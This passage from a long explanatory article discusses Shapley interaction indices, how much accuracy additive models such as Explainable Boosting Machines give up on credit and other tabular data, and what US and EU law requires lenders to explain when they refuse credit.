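Even with fast software, limited data can cause errors in estimated interactions. An interventional value function averages over reference cases, and calculating a high-order interaction requires adding and subtracting many such averages. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this on checkerboard patterns, whose output consists of a single interaction among a known number of features. They recovered an interaction of three features precisely. They could also detect an interaction of seven, but measuring it precisely would have taken an impractical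 number of reference cases. With too few cases, the estimates showed false interactions among smaller sets of features.

### Longer lists and their readers

Shapley interaction indices add entries for pairs of features, which can make an explanation much clearer. shapiq's *What Are Shapley Interactions, and Why Should You Care?* illustrates this with the predicted price of a house near San Francisco. The Shapley values credit both longitude and latitude. When pairs are included, longitude keeps a large effect of its own, which reflects distance from the ocean, while latitude's contribution is assigned to the pair. This happens because the price depends on location, which neither coordinate identifies alone. The size of the interaction also depends on the choice of coordinates. Using one axis along the coast and another running inland would divide the same price differently.

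At higher orders, the list becomes unreadable. For the German loans, a list up to order 5 would have 21,699 entries. Bordt and von Luxburg instead draw a chart with one bar per feature, splitting each interaction equally among its features and colouring it by the number of features involved. The pieces of each bar add up to the feature's Shapley value, so the chart shows how much of that value comes from interactions, but it generally can't show which features interact. Muschalik and colleagues warn that information overload may lead users to misread explanations. Experiments with readers are needed to find out whether people can use interaction terms at all.

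### Are the indices still additive?

An interaction index that sums to the output does not remove the problem with additive explanations, because it is still a sum, with sets of features in place of single ones. At full order, its list of terms is the original table of outputs in another form. At lower orders, it has to spread the remaining interactions over its entries by convention, as the Shapley value does.

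The extra entries still give information that Shapley values lack. Suppose the applicant with all three problems wants to know how far the risk would fall if one disappeared. The applicant can estimate this from a list of pairs by adding every entry that includes that problem.

| Estimated from | Without late payment | Without heavy card use | Without thin file |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 20 | 18 | 8 |
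| Shapley values | 10.5 | 8.5 | 4 |
| Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | 18 | 16 | 6 |
| n-Shapley and Faith-Shap, order 2 | 19 | 17 | 7 |

The Shapley values predict about half of the true fall, while both kinds of pairwise list predict it to within 2 points. Listing pairs at all matters much more here than which index is used, though the choice of index seemed troubling for the main effects.

Muschalik and colleagues measured this gain by using lists of each order to reproduce a model's outputs for all sets of features. They scored the result with a weighted R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a list that does no better than a constant. In the credit example, the Shapley values score 0.33, Shapley-Taylor of order 2 scores 0.97, and n-Shapley and Faith-Shap score 0.99. For a prediction of Californian house prices, the Shapley values scored 0.36. Adding pairs improved the match considerably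 across the tasks they examined.

The gain depends on each interaction involving only a few features. When Muschalik and colleagues constructed a function with a single interaction among eight features, the Shapley values scored −0.57, and the list had to include high-order interactions before it reproduced the function well. For the clock-addition network, an interaction index would replace "50 percent due to each number" with "100 percent due to the pair", which is a better description but is still the same for every sum.

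Some simple rules also have no short list at any order. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with at least three of five warning signs, a rule most people would understand at once. Its dividends are 1 for each of the ten triples, −3 for each of the five sets of four, and 6 for the full set. These sixteen numbers describe the rule exactly, but a reader would have trouble recovering it from them. Bordt and von Luxburg make a similar point about classifiers that copy the answer of the most similar past cases. These classifiers had some of the highest levels of interaction in their tests, yet a user can understand a decision by looking at the past cases it relied on.

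## How much accuracy do additive models give up?

A lender that does not want to explain interactions can use a model that has none, or one with a few pairwise terms that anyone can inspect. Researchers have argued for 25 years about how much accuracy such models give up. On four public credit datasets, a modern GAM with pairwise terms comes within 0.01 AUC of the best competitor. On some other tabular datasets the gap is much larger, and additive models of raw pixels hardly work.

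### Breiman, Rudin and the trade-off

The statistician Leo Breiman, who developed random forests, made the best-known case for flexible prediction in a 2001 essay on the two cultures of statistical modelling. He complained that most statisticians assumed a simple formula for how their data arose, then drew conclusions from it even if it predicted badly. He wanted to judge models by accuracy on new cases. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and random forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He thought accuracy and interpretability generally conflict, so he advised researchers to find the most accurate model first and then extract information from it, as post-hoc explanation methods now try to do.

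Others doubted that complex models were much more accurate. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often reach more than 90 percent of the predictive power of complex ones on a widely used collection of datasets. The paper recommends starting with a simple model and moving to a GAM before trying anything more complex. But giving up the remaining predictive power can still cost a lender a lot of money if it decides on millions of applications.

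The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin went further in a 2019 article, urging people to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. She called the trade-off a myth for data whose features are meaningful and well prepared. She also argued that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model everywhere, it could replace the model. Interpretability can also improve accuracy, since people who can read a model are more likely to notice and correct errors in the data. Rudin conceded that good interpretable models can take more computation and expertise to build.

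One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that some US courts use to predict reoffending and that can draw on more than 130 factors. In data from one Florida county, three short rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as accurately. But these rules are not additive, because the first applies only to people who are both male and aged 18 to 20, which is an interaction. Even if Rudin is right that an accurate model can nearly always be readable, that does not mean the model can be a sum of separate effects.

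### The argument from many good models

Breiman also described what he called the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30, and several of the resulting regressions may be almost equally accurate but imply different explanations. Breiman saw this as a reason to distrust the explanation drawn from any one simple model. Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr later used the same effect to argue that accurate simple models should be common.

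They define the Rashomon set as all the models that are nearly as accurate as the best one:

R(θ) = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

Here F is the whole family of models, L(f) is the error of model f on the data, f* is the model with the lowest error, and θ is the extra error that the user will tolerate. Suppose every model in F has a simple model within some distance δ of it. Suppose also that everything within δ of some accurate model belongs to the Rashomon set. Then the simple model nearest to that accurate model belongs to the set as well.

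The argument is valid, but either condition can fail. For the XOR function, the best additive model outputs 1/2 in every case. Many networks compute XOR perfectly, but no additive model approximates any of them well. Having many good models helps only if the simple ones are spread among them. The argument also establishes only that a simple model exists, which may be hard to find.

People cannot count all the accurate neural networks for a dataset, so Semenova and colleagues looked for a practical sign that the Rashomon set is large. They found that it tends to be large when very different methods reach similar accuracy on the dataset. In later work, they argued that noisy outcomes also tend to make it larger. Loan defaults are noisy because two borrowers with identical files can fare differently if one loses a job. This gives some reason to expect simple models to do well in credit scoring,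 but the expectation still has to be tested on data.

### How an Explainable Boosting Machine learns

Many recent tests of additive models use the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a GAM built from small decision trees. Yin Lou, Rich Caruana and colleagues published the version with pairwise terms in 2013, and Microsoft researchers later released it as free software. For a yes-or-no outcome, the model is

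log-odds = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where each fᵢ is the curve for one feature, and the second sum covers a limited number of pairs.

The algorithm learns the curves first. It sorts each feature's values into bins, trains a very small tree on the first feature alone, and adds a small fraction of that tree's prediction to the model. It then trains a tree on the second feature to reduce the remaining errors, and so on through all the features. It may repeat this cycle thousands of times. Because each tree uses only one feature, all the trees for card utilization add up to a single step-shaped curve. Adding only a small fraction each time keeps the model from attributing the whole shared effect of two correlated features to whichever comes first.

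The algorithm then looks for pairs of features that explain the errors the curves leave. In the earlier lender's table, with all four groups equally common, the best additive model is 2.75 points too low for applicants with both problems or neither, and 2.75 points too high for applicants with exactly one. Another tree on late payments alone would not help, because the errors average zero among people with late payments and among people without them. A tree that splits on both features separates the four groups and removes the error.

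A procedure called FAST runs this check on every pair of features. For each pair, it tries different cut points that divide the cases into four quadrants, and calculates how much the squared error would fall if the model added each quadrant's average error to its predictions. It then ranks the pairs by their largest reduction. The EBM keeps as many of the top pairs as the user allows and learns a small two-way table for each, in the same gradual way as the curves.

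FAST can miss interactions among more than two features. Suppose an outcome depends on whether an odd number of three features are present, and all combinations are equally common. The average error is then zero in every quadrant of every pair, so FAST finds nothing, and pairwise terms could not represent the rule anyway. Size is another difficulty, since a model with 652 features has 212,226 possible pairs. Even without pairs, it would have 652 curves, and few people would read them all.

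The standard EBM includes some pairwise terms, so its results show how much accuracy a model loses when it can use only single-factor curves and a few of those terms. A model with no interactions could do worse.

### Comparisons across many datasets

In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They searched widely for good settings for each model, using 68,500 model runs, and examined the GAMs' plots to judge how readable they were. They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data. This would still be true if GAMs were less accurate on some of the 20 datasets, so it is a weaker claim than saying that GAMs give up no accuracy.

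A much larger comparison, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), tested nine interpretable methods for predicting quantities on 137 datasets and seven for predicting yes-or-no outcomes on 79. For quantities, the EBM ranked first, followed by a group that included symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. Ordinary linear models ranked near the bottom. For yes-or-no outcomes, the EBM had only a slight lead, and most of the other methods were hard to tell apart.

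Billa and colleagues also tried to predict which method would perform best from properties of the dataset, such as its size and how close it was to linear. This worked well when the outcome was a quantity but failed when it was yes-or-no. A lender therefore can't tell from a description of its data that an additive model will be good enough, and has to train several models and compare them. The study included no black-box models, so it shows which interpretable method to try first but not how much accuracy is lost by using one instead of a black box.

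An earlier study found that IGANN, a GAM made from small neural networks, could beat the EBM on the same collection of datasets. Billa and colleagues usually found the opposite, and they attribute the difference to the earlier study setting the EBM's number of interactions to zero. Their explanation suggests that pairwise terms can improve accuracy.

The best source for comparing additive models with black boxes is *TabArena*, a continuously updated benchmark introduced by Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025). They examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept only 51, because many of the others were duplicates, had quality problems or were not really tabular. They then trained about 25 million models of 16 kinds. The benchmark ranks models by Elo rating, as in chess, and treats each dataset as a match. A model with a 400-point lead should win about ten times for every loss.

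| Model | 2025, default settings | 2025, tuned and combined | June 2026, best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 856 | 919 | 962 |
| EBM | 1202 | 1292 | 1272 |
| XGBoost | 1229 | 1446 | 1375 |
| LightGBM | 1206 | 1532 | 1433 |
| TabPFN-3 | – | – | 1673 |

LightGBM, a tree ensemble like XGBoost, matched the EBM when both used default settings. Erickson and colleagues also tried 200 other settings for each model and combined the best results, which raised LightGBM's rating by 326 points and the EBM's by 90. With both models treated this way, LightGBM should beat the EBM on about four datasets in five.

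Elo ratings count a narrow win the same as a wide one, so Erickson and colleagues also compared each model's error on each dataset with the best model's error on that dataset. After tuning, the best model's error was on average 14 percent below the EBM's, 8 percent below LightGBM's and 31 percent below the linear models'. By this measure, the EBM is closer to LightGBM than to a linear model.

The June 2026 ratings come from Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, which republishes the benchmark's results. Ratings depend on which other models take part, so the fall from 1292 to 1272 does not mean that the EBM got worse. The main change was that stronger tabular foundation models arrived, such as TabPFN-3. Developers train these transformers in advance on a huge number of tables, often artificial ones, and the models can then make predictions from a user's new table without further training.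 TabPFN-3's lead of about 400 points implies that it should beat the EBM on about 91 percent of datasets. In 2025, the strongest entries led the EBM by less than 300 points.

These models are still improving. *Tabular Models Benchmark* (Kalelioğlu, 2026) compared 13 models on 19 datasets in October, and a successor to TabPFN-3 came only third. Logistic regression rated slightly above XGBoost, the reverse of their order in TabArena, so rankings evidently depend a good deal on the datasets and procedures. The comparison did not include an EBM.

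### Where the losses are large

The averages hide big differences between datasets. One TabArena dataset contains 1,503 wind-tunnel measurements of the noise from an aircraft wing section, with five features such as air speed and wing angle. The typical error was 1.9 decibels for the EBM, 1.5 for LightGBM and 1.1 for the best model. On a dataset about protein structure, the EBM's error was 25 percent higher than LightGBM's. The EBM had an AUC of 0.807 for predicting whether drivers would accept a coupon, compared with 0.845 for LightGBM. But the EBM was slightly more accurate than LightGBM at predicting medical insurance expenses.

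*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) gives the usual explanation that GAMs lose performance on datasets dominated by high-order interactions but remain competitive on tabular data, especially small datasets. The wing measurements fit the first half of that explanation. They also fit the argument about noise, because a wind tunnel gives nearly the same result each time, and a flexible model can keep improving by learning the exact pattern. But the same reasoning does not work for concrete. The EBM's error was only about 4 percent higher than LightGBM's there, even though the strength of concrete also follows from physical and chemical laws.

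None of this evidence applies to images, because Erickson and colleagues excluded tables made from images, text or audio. At least 16 of the datasets they rejected were pictures of handwritten digits or letters, which earlier researchers had used to compare tabular models.

An additive model of an image has one curve for each pixel. It can learn that a bright pixel near the top makes a landscape more likely, because skies are often bright. But it cannot recognize a cat that may be light on a dark background or dark on a light one, because the same pixel would have to count for a cat in one picture and against it in another. Adding pairwise terms does not solve this for images, because a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.26 billion pairs, and the outline of a cat depends on many pixels at once.

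Text is a less extreme case. A model that gives each word a fixed weight can often sort messages by topic, and measurements by Kang and colleagues suggest that it could come fairly close to a language model on short film reviews. It would be a poor substitute on questions about a paragraph, where single words explained less than a third of the variance.

One way to avoid losing accuracy is to make only the model's last step additive. Rudin and several colleagues built an image classifier that compares parts of a bird photograph with parts of training images and then adds up weighted similarity scores. They reported accuracy comparable to that of similar ordinary networks. A user can see how many points a certain wing patch contributed, but the additive explanation doesn't cover how the similarity scores were computed, and the network that computes them is as full of interactions as any other.

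### Credit data

In 2018 FICO, the company behind the most widely used US credit scores, ran a public challenge to build a model of home equity loans and explain it. FICO provided the records of about 10,000 applicants, with 23 features each. A team that included Rudin sorted the features into ten groups, calculated a small risk score for each group and combined the ten scores. FICO gave the team a special award for a model that users could inspect at every step. The winning team, from IBM, also submitted a readable model rather than an explanation of a black box. Its model used short logical rules.

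TabArena includes the same dataset and three others about consumer credit. The table gives the AUC after tuning and combining, with the best single model of any kind in the last column.

| Dataset | Borrowers | Logistic regression | EBM | LightGBM | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit, from a 2011 contest | 150,000 | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| Credit cards in Taiwan | 30,000 | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
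| Home equity loans, from the FICO challenge | 10,459 | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| German loans | 1,000 | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.796 | 0.796 |

On the three larger datasets, the EBM closes at least nine-tenths of the gap between logistic regression and LightGBM. Most of what boosted trees gain over logistic regression must therefore come from curved effects and pairwise interactions, which the EBM can represent, and very little from interactions among three or more features. The German dataset is too small to support a conclusion. Its results varied by about 0.02 between repetitions, which is about the same as the EBM's lead over LightGBM with default settings (0.790 to 0.771).

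This is good evidence for Rudin's position on credit, but the datasets have only 10 to 23 features, while a credit bureau can supply hundreds. Some of the features also already contain an interaction. Credit utilization is the balance divided by the credit limit, so the effect of an extra $1,000 of debt depends on the limit. An additive model that uses utilization as an input is therefore not additive in the balance and the limit. People who prepare features well can build many of the important interactions into the inputs, which helps explain why additive models do well in an industry that has spent decades refining its variables.

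AUC can also miss interactions that matter to a lender. Suppose there are 100 applicants of each kind in the lender's table, with risks of 5, 8, 6 and 20 percent. The best additive model estimates 2.25, 10.75, 8.75 and 17.25 percent. All four estimates are wrong, but they rank the groups correctly, so the additive model and the true risks both have an AUC of 0.67. A lender that approves a fixed number of applicants, safest first, would make the same decisions with either. But if it used the additive estimates to set interest rates, it would charge too little to the safest and riskiest groups and too much to the two in between.

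In 2022, Elena Dumitrescu and colleagues proposed penalised logistic tree regression, which adds interactions to logistic regression. It trains many small decision trees on one or two features each and turns their branches into yes-or-no rules, such as "has a late payment and uses more than 80 percent of the credit limit". A logistic regression then gives each rule a weight, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful rules to zero. The result is a scorecard, a form lenders already know, in which some lines apply only to a combination of problems. On four real credit datasets, the method predicted default significantly better than ordinary logistic regression and was competitive with a random forest.

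### A gap that interactions do not explain by themselves

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a study by FinRegLab and Stanford researchers, reports a larger and more realistic test using data from one of the three national credit bureaus in the United States. The researchers predicted which people who applied for a credit card in 2011 or 2012 would default within two years of opening one. They needed the models to test explanation tools, but the models' accuracy is useful in itself.

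| Model | Features | How the researchers chose the settings | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 44 | By hand | 0.820 |
| Small neural network | 44 | By hand | 0.802 |
| XGBoost | 652 | Automated search | 0.871 |
| Large neural network | 652 | Automated search | 0.860 |

The difference of 0.051 between logistic regression and XGBoost doesn't isolate the effect of additivity, because XGBoost also had almost 15 times as many features and better-tuned settings. An automatic procedure had picked the 44 features for their usefulness in a linear model, so it may have excluded features that matter only in combination with others or have a nonlinear effect.

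Two comparisons in the table suggest that these other differences matter a great deal. First, the small network had a lower AUC than logistic regression with the same 44 features, even though only the network can represent interactions. (The network was slightly ahead on another measure, the largest separation between the scores of defaulters and non-defaulters.) Second, the large network's AUC was 0.058 higher than the small one's, a bigger gap than XGBoost's lead over logistic regression. Both networks can represent interactions, so more features, a larger network and better tuning were enough to produce that gap.

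In the same study, four technology companies supplied six more models, trained on the same data, with AUCs from 0.844 to 0.871. Blattner and colleagues do not say which model got which score. One of the six combined four generalized linear models, the family that includes logistic regression, and another used only 20 features and a method its maker designed to be interpretable. Only one of the six scored below 0.863, so at least one of these two came within 0.008 of XGBoost. Either may contain some interactions, since a model that is linear in its terms or easy to read can still include products of features. Still, the result makes it doubtful that a readable model must give up anything like 0.051.

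These figures support the claim that lenders gain from using more information and better methods, but they do not show how much of the gain requires interactions. To measure that, researchers would have to train an additive model, a GAM with pairwise interactions and XGBoost on the same 652 features, with the same amount of tuning. Blattner and colleagues caution that their logistic regression was probably more complex than the models lenders used before machine learning, so a lender that replaces an old scorecard might gain more than 0.051.

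All these AUCs also cover only people who received credit. About a third of the applicants in the test sample had no recorded outcome, mainly because lenders had rejected them. We cannot tell from such data how well an additive model ranks rejected applicants, who are the people who receive the explanations.

### What the gap is worth

We can roughly estimate how many loans will default from a model's AUC if we assume that the scores of defaulters and non-defaulters each follow a bell curve of the same width. Suppose 15 percent of applicants would default, as in the Stanford test data, and a lender approves the safest 800 of every 1,000. About 64 of those 800 would default with an AUC of 0.820, and about 51 with an AUC of 0.871. With the higher AUC, the lender could instead approve about 860 applicants and keep the default rate among its borrowers at 8 percent.

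On the same assumptions, a gap of 0.002, like the one between the EBM and LightGBM on Give Me Some Credit, would change the number of defaults by about one per 2,000 applicants. Many other considerations could outweigh a difference that small, including the work of explaining and checking the more complex model.

In 2023, Jean Dessain and colleagues estimated how much interpretable models cost a lender, using more than 50,000 real credit exposures and the European Central Bank's requirements for credit models. They compared black boxes such as XGBoost and neural networks with logistic regression and GAMs. Lending with the best black box returned between 0.15 and 0.20 percentage points more per year on the money invested than lending with the best inherently interpretable model. On a loan book of €1 billion, that is €1.5 million to €2 million a year. The model with the best statistical scores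 was not necessarily the most profitable, and the cost of interpretability rose with the amount of risk the lender was willing to take. When experts smoothed the GAMs' curves to remove implausible bumps, the models became easier to explain and performed just as well.

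## What does the law require lenders to explain?

The main American and European rules on credit decisions don't require lenders to give percentages, or shares that add up to the result. American rules require a short list of factors. European rules require an account of how the system reached its result, and the EU's highest court has indicated that it may be enough to tell people how different data would have changed the result. A lender that uses additive shares has therefore chosen one of several ways to comply.

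### The American list of reasons

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. Two years later it widened the Act and gave refused applicants a right to specific reasons. The Senate committee behind the change thought that requiring reasons would make it harder for lenders to discriminate and would show applicants what was wrong with their credit standing. The committee's examples of reasons were separate facts about the applicant: a short residence in the area, a recent change of job and too much existing debt.

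The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* requires lenders to give the specific, principal reasons for refusing credit. Lenders cannot just cite internal standards or tell applicants that they failed to reach the passing score.

That last exclusion is awkward for a lender with a scorecard, because the lender rejects applicants for a low total score. An applicant who misses by 30 points might have passed with a better result on any of several lines, so no line is obviously the reason. In 1980, the law professor Winnie Taylor published an article in the *Buffalo Law Review* on how a statistical score could yield specific reasons. The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the regulation at the time, proposed an official commentary on it in *Equal Credit Opportunity; Revision of Regulation B; Official Staff Commentary* (1985).

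The current commentary describes two methods for choosing reasons. Both select the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average for that factor. The first method uses the average among applicants whose total was at or slightly above the passing score, and the second uses the average among all applicants. Lenders may also use any other method that produces substantially similar results to either of these.

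The two methods can disagree even about a simple additive scorecard. Suppose the passing score is 515 on the scorecard that subtracts 60 points for late payments, 40 for high card use and 25 for a short history. One applicant in five has late payments, half have high card use and two in five have a short history. All the applicants at or slightly above the passing score have a short history. Three quarters of them also have late payments, and the rest have high card use instead. The lender refuses an applicant with all three problems, who scores 475.

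| | Late payments | High card use | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points the refused applicant lost | 60 | 40 | 25 |
| Average loss, all applicants | 12 | 20 | 10 |
| Shortfall against all applicants | 48 | 20 | 15 |
| Average loss, applicants who just passed | 45 | 10 | 25 |
| Shortfall against applicants who just passed | 15 | 30 | 0 |

Late payments rank first under one method and card use under the other. The short credit history counts as a reason under only one method. The lender may use either method and does not have to tell the applicant which.

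For an additive scorecard, these shortfalls are the Shapley values computed with the corresponding reference group. A lender with an interacting model cannot apply either method as written, because no factor has its own points to compare with an average. The lender has to rely on the permission to use other methods, but it is unclear what the results of those methods would have to be similar to.

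The choice of method can change which factor ranks first. In the earlier example, either of two late payments raised the risk from 5 to 15 percent, and both together raised it to 16. Suppose a short history adds 2 points whatever else is in the file, and an applicant has all three problems. If the lender removes one problem at a time, the short history ranks first with 2 points and each late payment gets only 1, even though the two late payments together account for 11 of the 13 extra points. Shapley values give each late payment 5.5 points and the short history 2. The commentary forbids lenders to leave out a factor that was a principal reason, but it gives no test for deciding which factors are principal in a model like this. In a model with hundreds of features, removing one problem at a time could keep both late payments off the notice.

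### What the notice can leave out

Regulation B does not set the number of reasons a lender must give, but according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's commentary, giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender also does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, Appendix C to the regulation (as it stood in August 2026, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile) allows a notice to say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

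This permission lets lenders leave out much of the explanation that an interacting model needs. A late payment may have counted heavily only because the applicant also used the card heavily, but the lender can write just "late payments" because the rest concerns how and why the factor counted. The lender can also leave out the direction of an effect. If risk is lowest at average card utilization, an applicant could not tell from a notice that names only utilization whether to use the card more or less.

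Lenders must name the factors they actually used, even if applicants will not see how those factors relate to repaying a loan. The commentary's example is "age of automobile." If the car's age matters in a model only in combination with another factor, that reason would be accurate but very hard to understand on its own.

The regulation allows a lender to give a combination of factors as a reason but does not require it. Its sample form includes "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" and "excessive obligations in relation to income". Both describe a relation between two quantities, and neither quantity would be a reason by itself. A lender could also write "late payments on heavily used cards", but one that works from a list of single features will not come up with such a reason on its own.

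A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires something closer to a ranking. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit score must disclose the score and its key factors, which the Act defines as the elements that hurt that person's score, listed in order of importance based on their effect on it. The Federal Reserve Board's (2011) rule on these notices requires the score, its date and provider, the range of possible scores, and up to four key factors, or five if one is the number of recent inquiries about the consumer.

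So the Act assumes that each factor has an effect and that the effects can be ranked. For an additive score, this is true once someone has chosen a reference group. For a score with interactions, the ranking can also depend on how each effect is measured, as with the two late payments. But the Act does not require lenders to state the sizes of the effects, so they can comply without producing a percentage.

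Key factors explain a credit score, often one that a lender has bought from another company, while the reasons under Regulation B explain the lender's decision. A lender therefore cannot satisfy Regulation B just by repeating the key factors. If it uses a bureau's score as one input to a larger model, the applicant may get one list for the score and another for the refusal, and neither will show how the score combined with the other inputs.

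### The withdrawn guidance on complex models

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which took over most of Regulation B from the Board in 2011, issued two circulars in 2022 and 2023 on what these duties mean for machine learning. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with algorithms too complex for the lender to identify its reasons accurately. The Bureau said that the duty still applies, and that a lender cannot defend itself by saying it does not understand its own model. In a footnote, it warned that post-hoc explanations approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for models that are hard to interpret.

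The footnote fits LIME but is harder to apply to Shapley values. A lender can check that the software calculated them correctly, but that does not show that an average over orders is the right meaning of "principal reason".

In the second circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (2023) said that lenders using complex models could not tick reasons on the sample form that did not accurately reflect the actual ones. If a model marked an applicant down because of their profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be enough. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where or how they spent money, it would probably have to give more detail than "purchasing history".

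The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal affects the content of notices less than it might seem, because the regulation that the circulars interpreted remains in place. Under Appendix C, ticking the closest reason on the form is still not enough when the form does not list the factor the lender used. But lenders no longer have the agency's published view on post-hoc methods, which the regulation does not mention.

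### The European right to an explanation

Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The right is tied to Article 22, which restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Neither article mentions factors or reasons, so the courts have had to work out what counts as meaningful information.

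In the SCHUFA case of 2023, which concerned Germany's main credit agency, the Court of Justice first had to decide whether a credit score counts as a decision, since the agency that calculates it usually isn't the lender. The court held that a score does count if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with someone. The judgment left open how much the person is entitled to know, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

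The Court of Justice of the European Union took up that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her creditworthiness as insufficient. The company that made the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, gave her a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had been "given equal weighting". An Austrian court found this explanation inadequate. The explanation also appeared to be wrong, because the score CK received indicated very good credit standing.

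Equal weights are about the simplest additive explanation possible, but CK could not tell from them what the data had contributed or why the operator had received such a different result. The Court of Justice held that if the actual profile differed from the one CK had seen, the company would have to explain the difference.

A court in Vienna appointed an expert to help decide what information the company had to give CK. The expert wanted the company to disclose the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated with the same rule over the surrounding twelve months, so that CK could check the information.

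This describes a scorecard well. Each factor has bins, each bin has a value, and anyone with the table and the formula can redo the sum. If the Court had adopted the expert's list as the general standard, a company with a neural network could only have entered values produced by a rule such as the Shapley value.

The Court chose a more flexible standard and recognised a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to obtain the result from a person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard, because few people could understand them. But complexity does not excuse a company from explaining. The explanation must at least let the person understand which of their data the system used, and it must be good enough for them to contest the decision.

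The judges added that, for a profile like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent to tell her the extent to which a change in her data would have led to a different result. They neither required this nor ruled out giving a value for each factor. Still, it is the only specific form of explanation they endorsed, and it does not need an additive model, because anyone who can run a model can change an input and run it again.

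The Court also held that companies cannot automatically withhold an explanation because they think it would reveal a trade secret. They must instead give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. The Court found that an Austrian provision generally excluding access in such cases was incompatible with the GDPR.

European data protection authorities do mention weights in their non-binding guidelines on automated decisions, adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, which the Court cited on other points. The authorities recommend telling people which factors a system takes into account and their respective weight "on an aggregate level". Such a weight describes the system in general, so it would be the same for every applicant and would not show how much a factor contributed to any one person's refusal.

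### Newer European rules

The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which became applicable on November 20, 2026, gives borrowers a more specific right. Under Article 18(8), if a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for human intervention. That includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the automated processing, its significance and its effects on the decision. The consumer can also respond to the lender and ask for a review. Unlike the GDPR right, this one does not depend on the decision being solely automated, so a lender whose staff sign off on every refusal still has to explain the model.

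The wording again concerns logic and effects, and does not require lenders to list the factors or state each one's share. Lenders could reasonably look to the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment for guidance, though the Court was interpreting a different law.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role that a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 86 applies from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for systems of this kind until December 2027 at the latest. The proposal would postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk but not Article 86 itself, so borrowers may have trouble relying on the right before those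 rules apply. Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it adds little in consumer credit.

### Colorado comes close, then steps back

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that came closer than any of these to requiring a share. After an unfavourable decision, a company would have had to disclose its principal reasons, including the degree to which an AI system had contributed and how. A company could have expressed that degree as a number, but the number would have described the system's part in the decision, alongside human judgment for example, rather than the part played by each feature. If a manager approves only applicants favoured by both the model and an interview, that number has the same problem as the shares assigned to a late payment combined with heavy card use.

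The law never took effect. In May 2026 Colorado replaced it with *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies from January 1, 2027. Within thirty days of an adverse outcome, a company must send a plain-language description of the decision and of the role the technology played. It must also explain how to request more information, such as the types and sources of personal data used, and how to exercise the rights to correct data and seek a human review. This list no longer includes the words "degree" and "principal reasons".

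The statute mentions principal factors in one other place, where it requires that an employee who reviews a contested decision have enough information to understand the principal factors that produced the system's output. The statute gives applicants no matching right. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) focuses mainly on data in summarising the bill's effect on banks, which will have to disclose the use of AI, show customers the data behind a refusal and let them correct mistakes.

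The Colorado Department of Law restored a requirement to give reasons in the rules it drafted to implement the bill. Its August 2026 draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would have required companies to describe the principal reasons "with specificity". Telling an applicant that the outcome rested on "credit score and length of employment" would have been specific enough. The draft did not require companies to rank the factors or state the size or direction of either one's effect.

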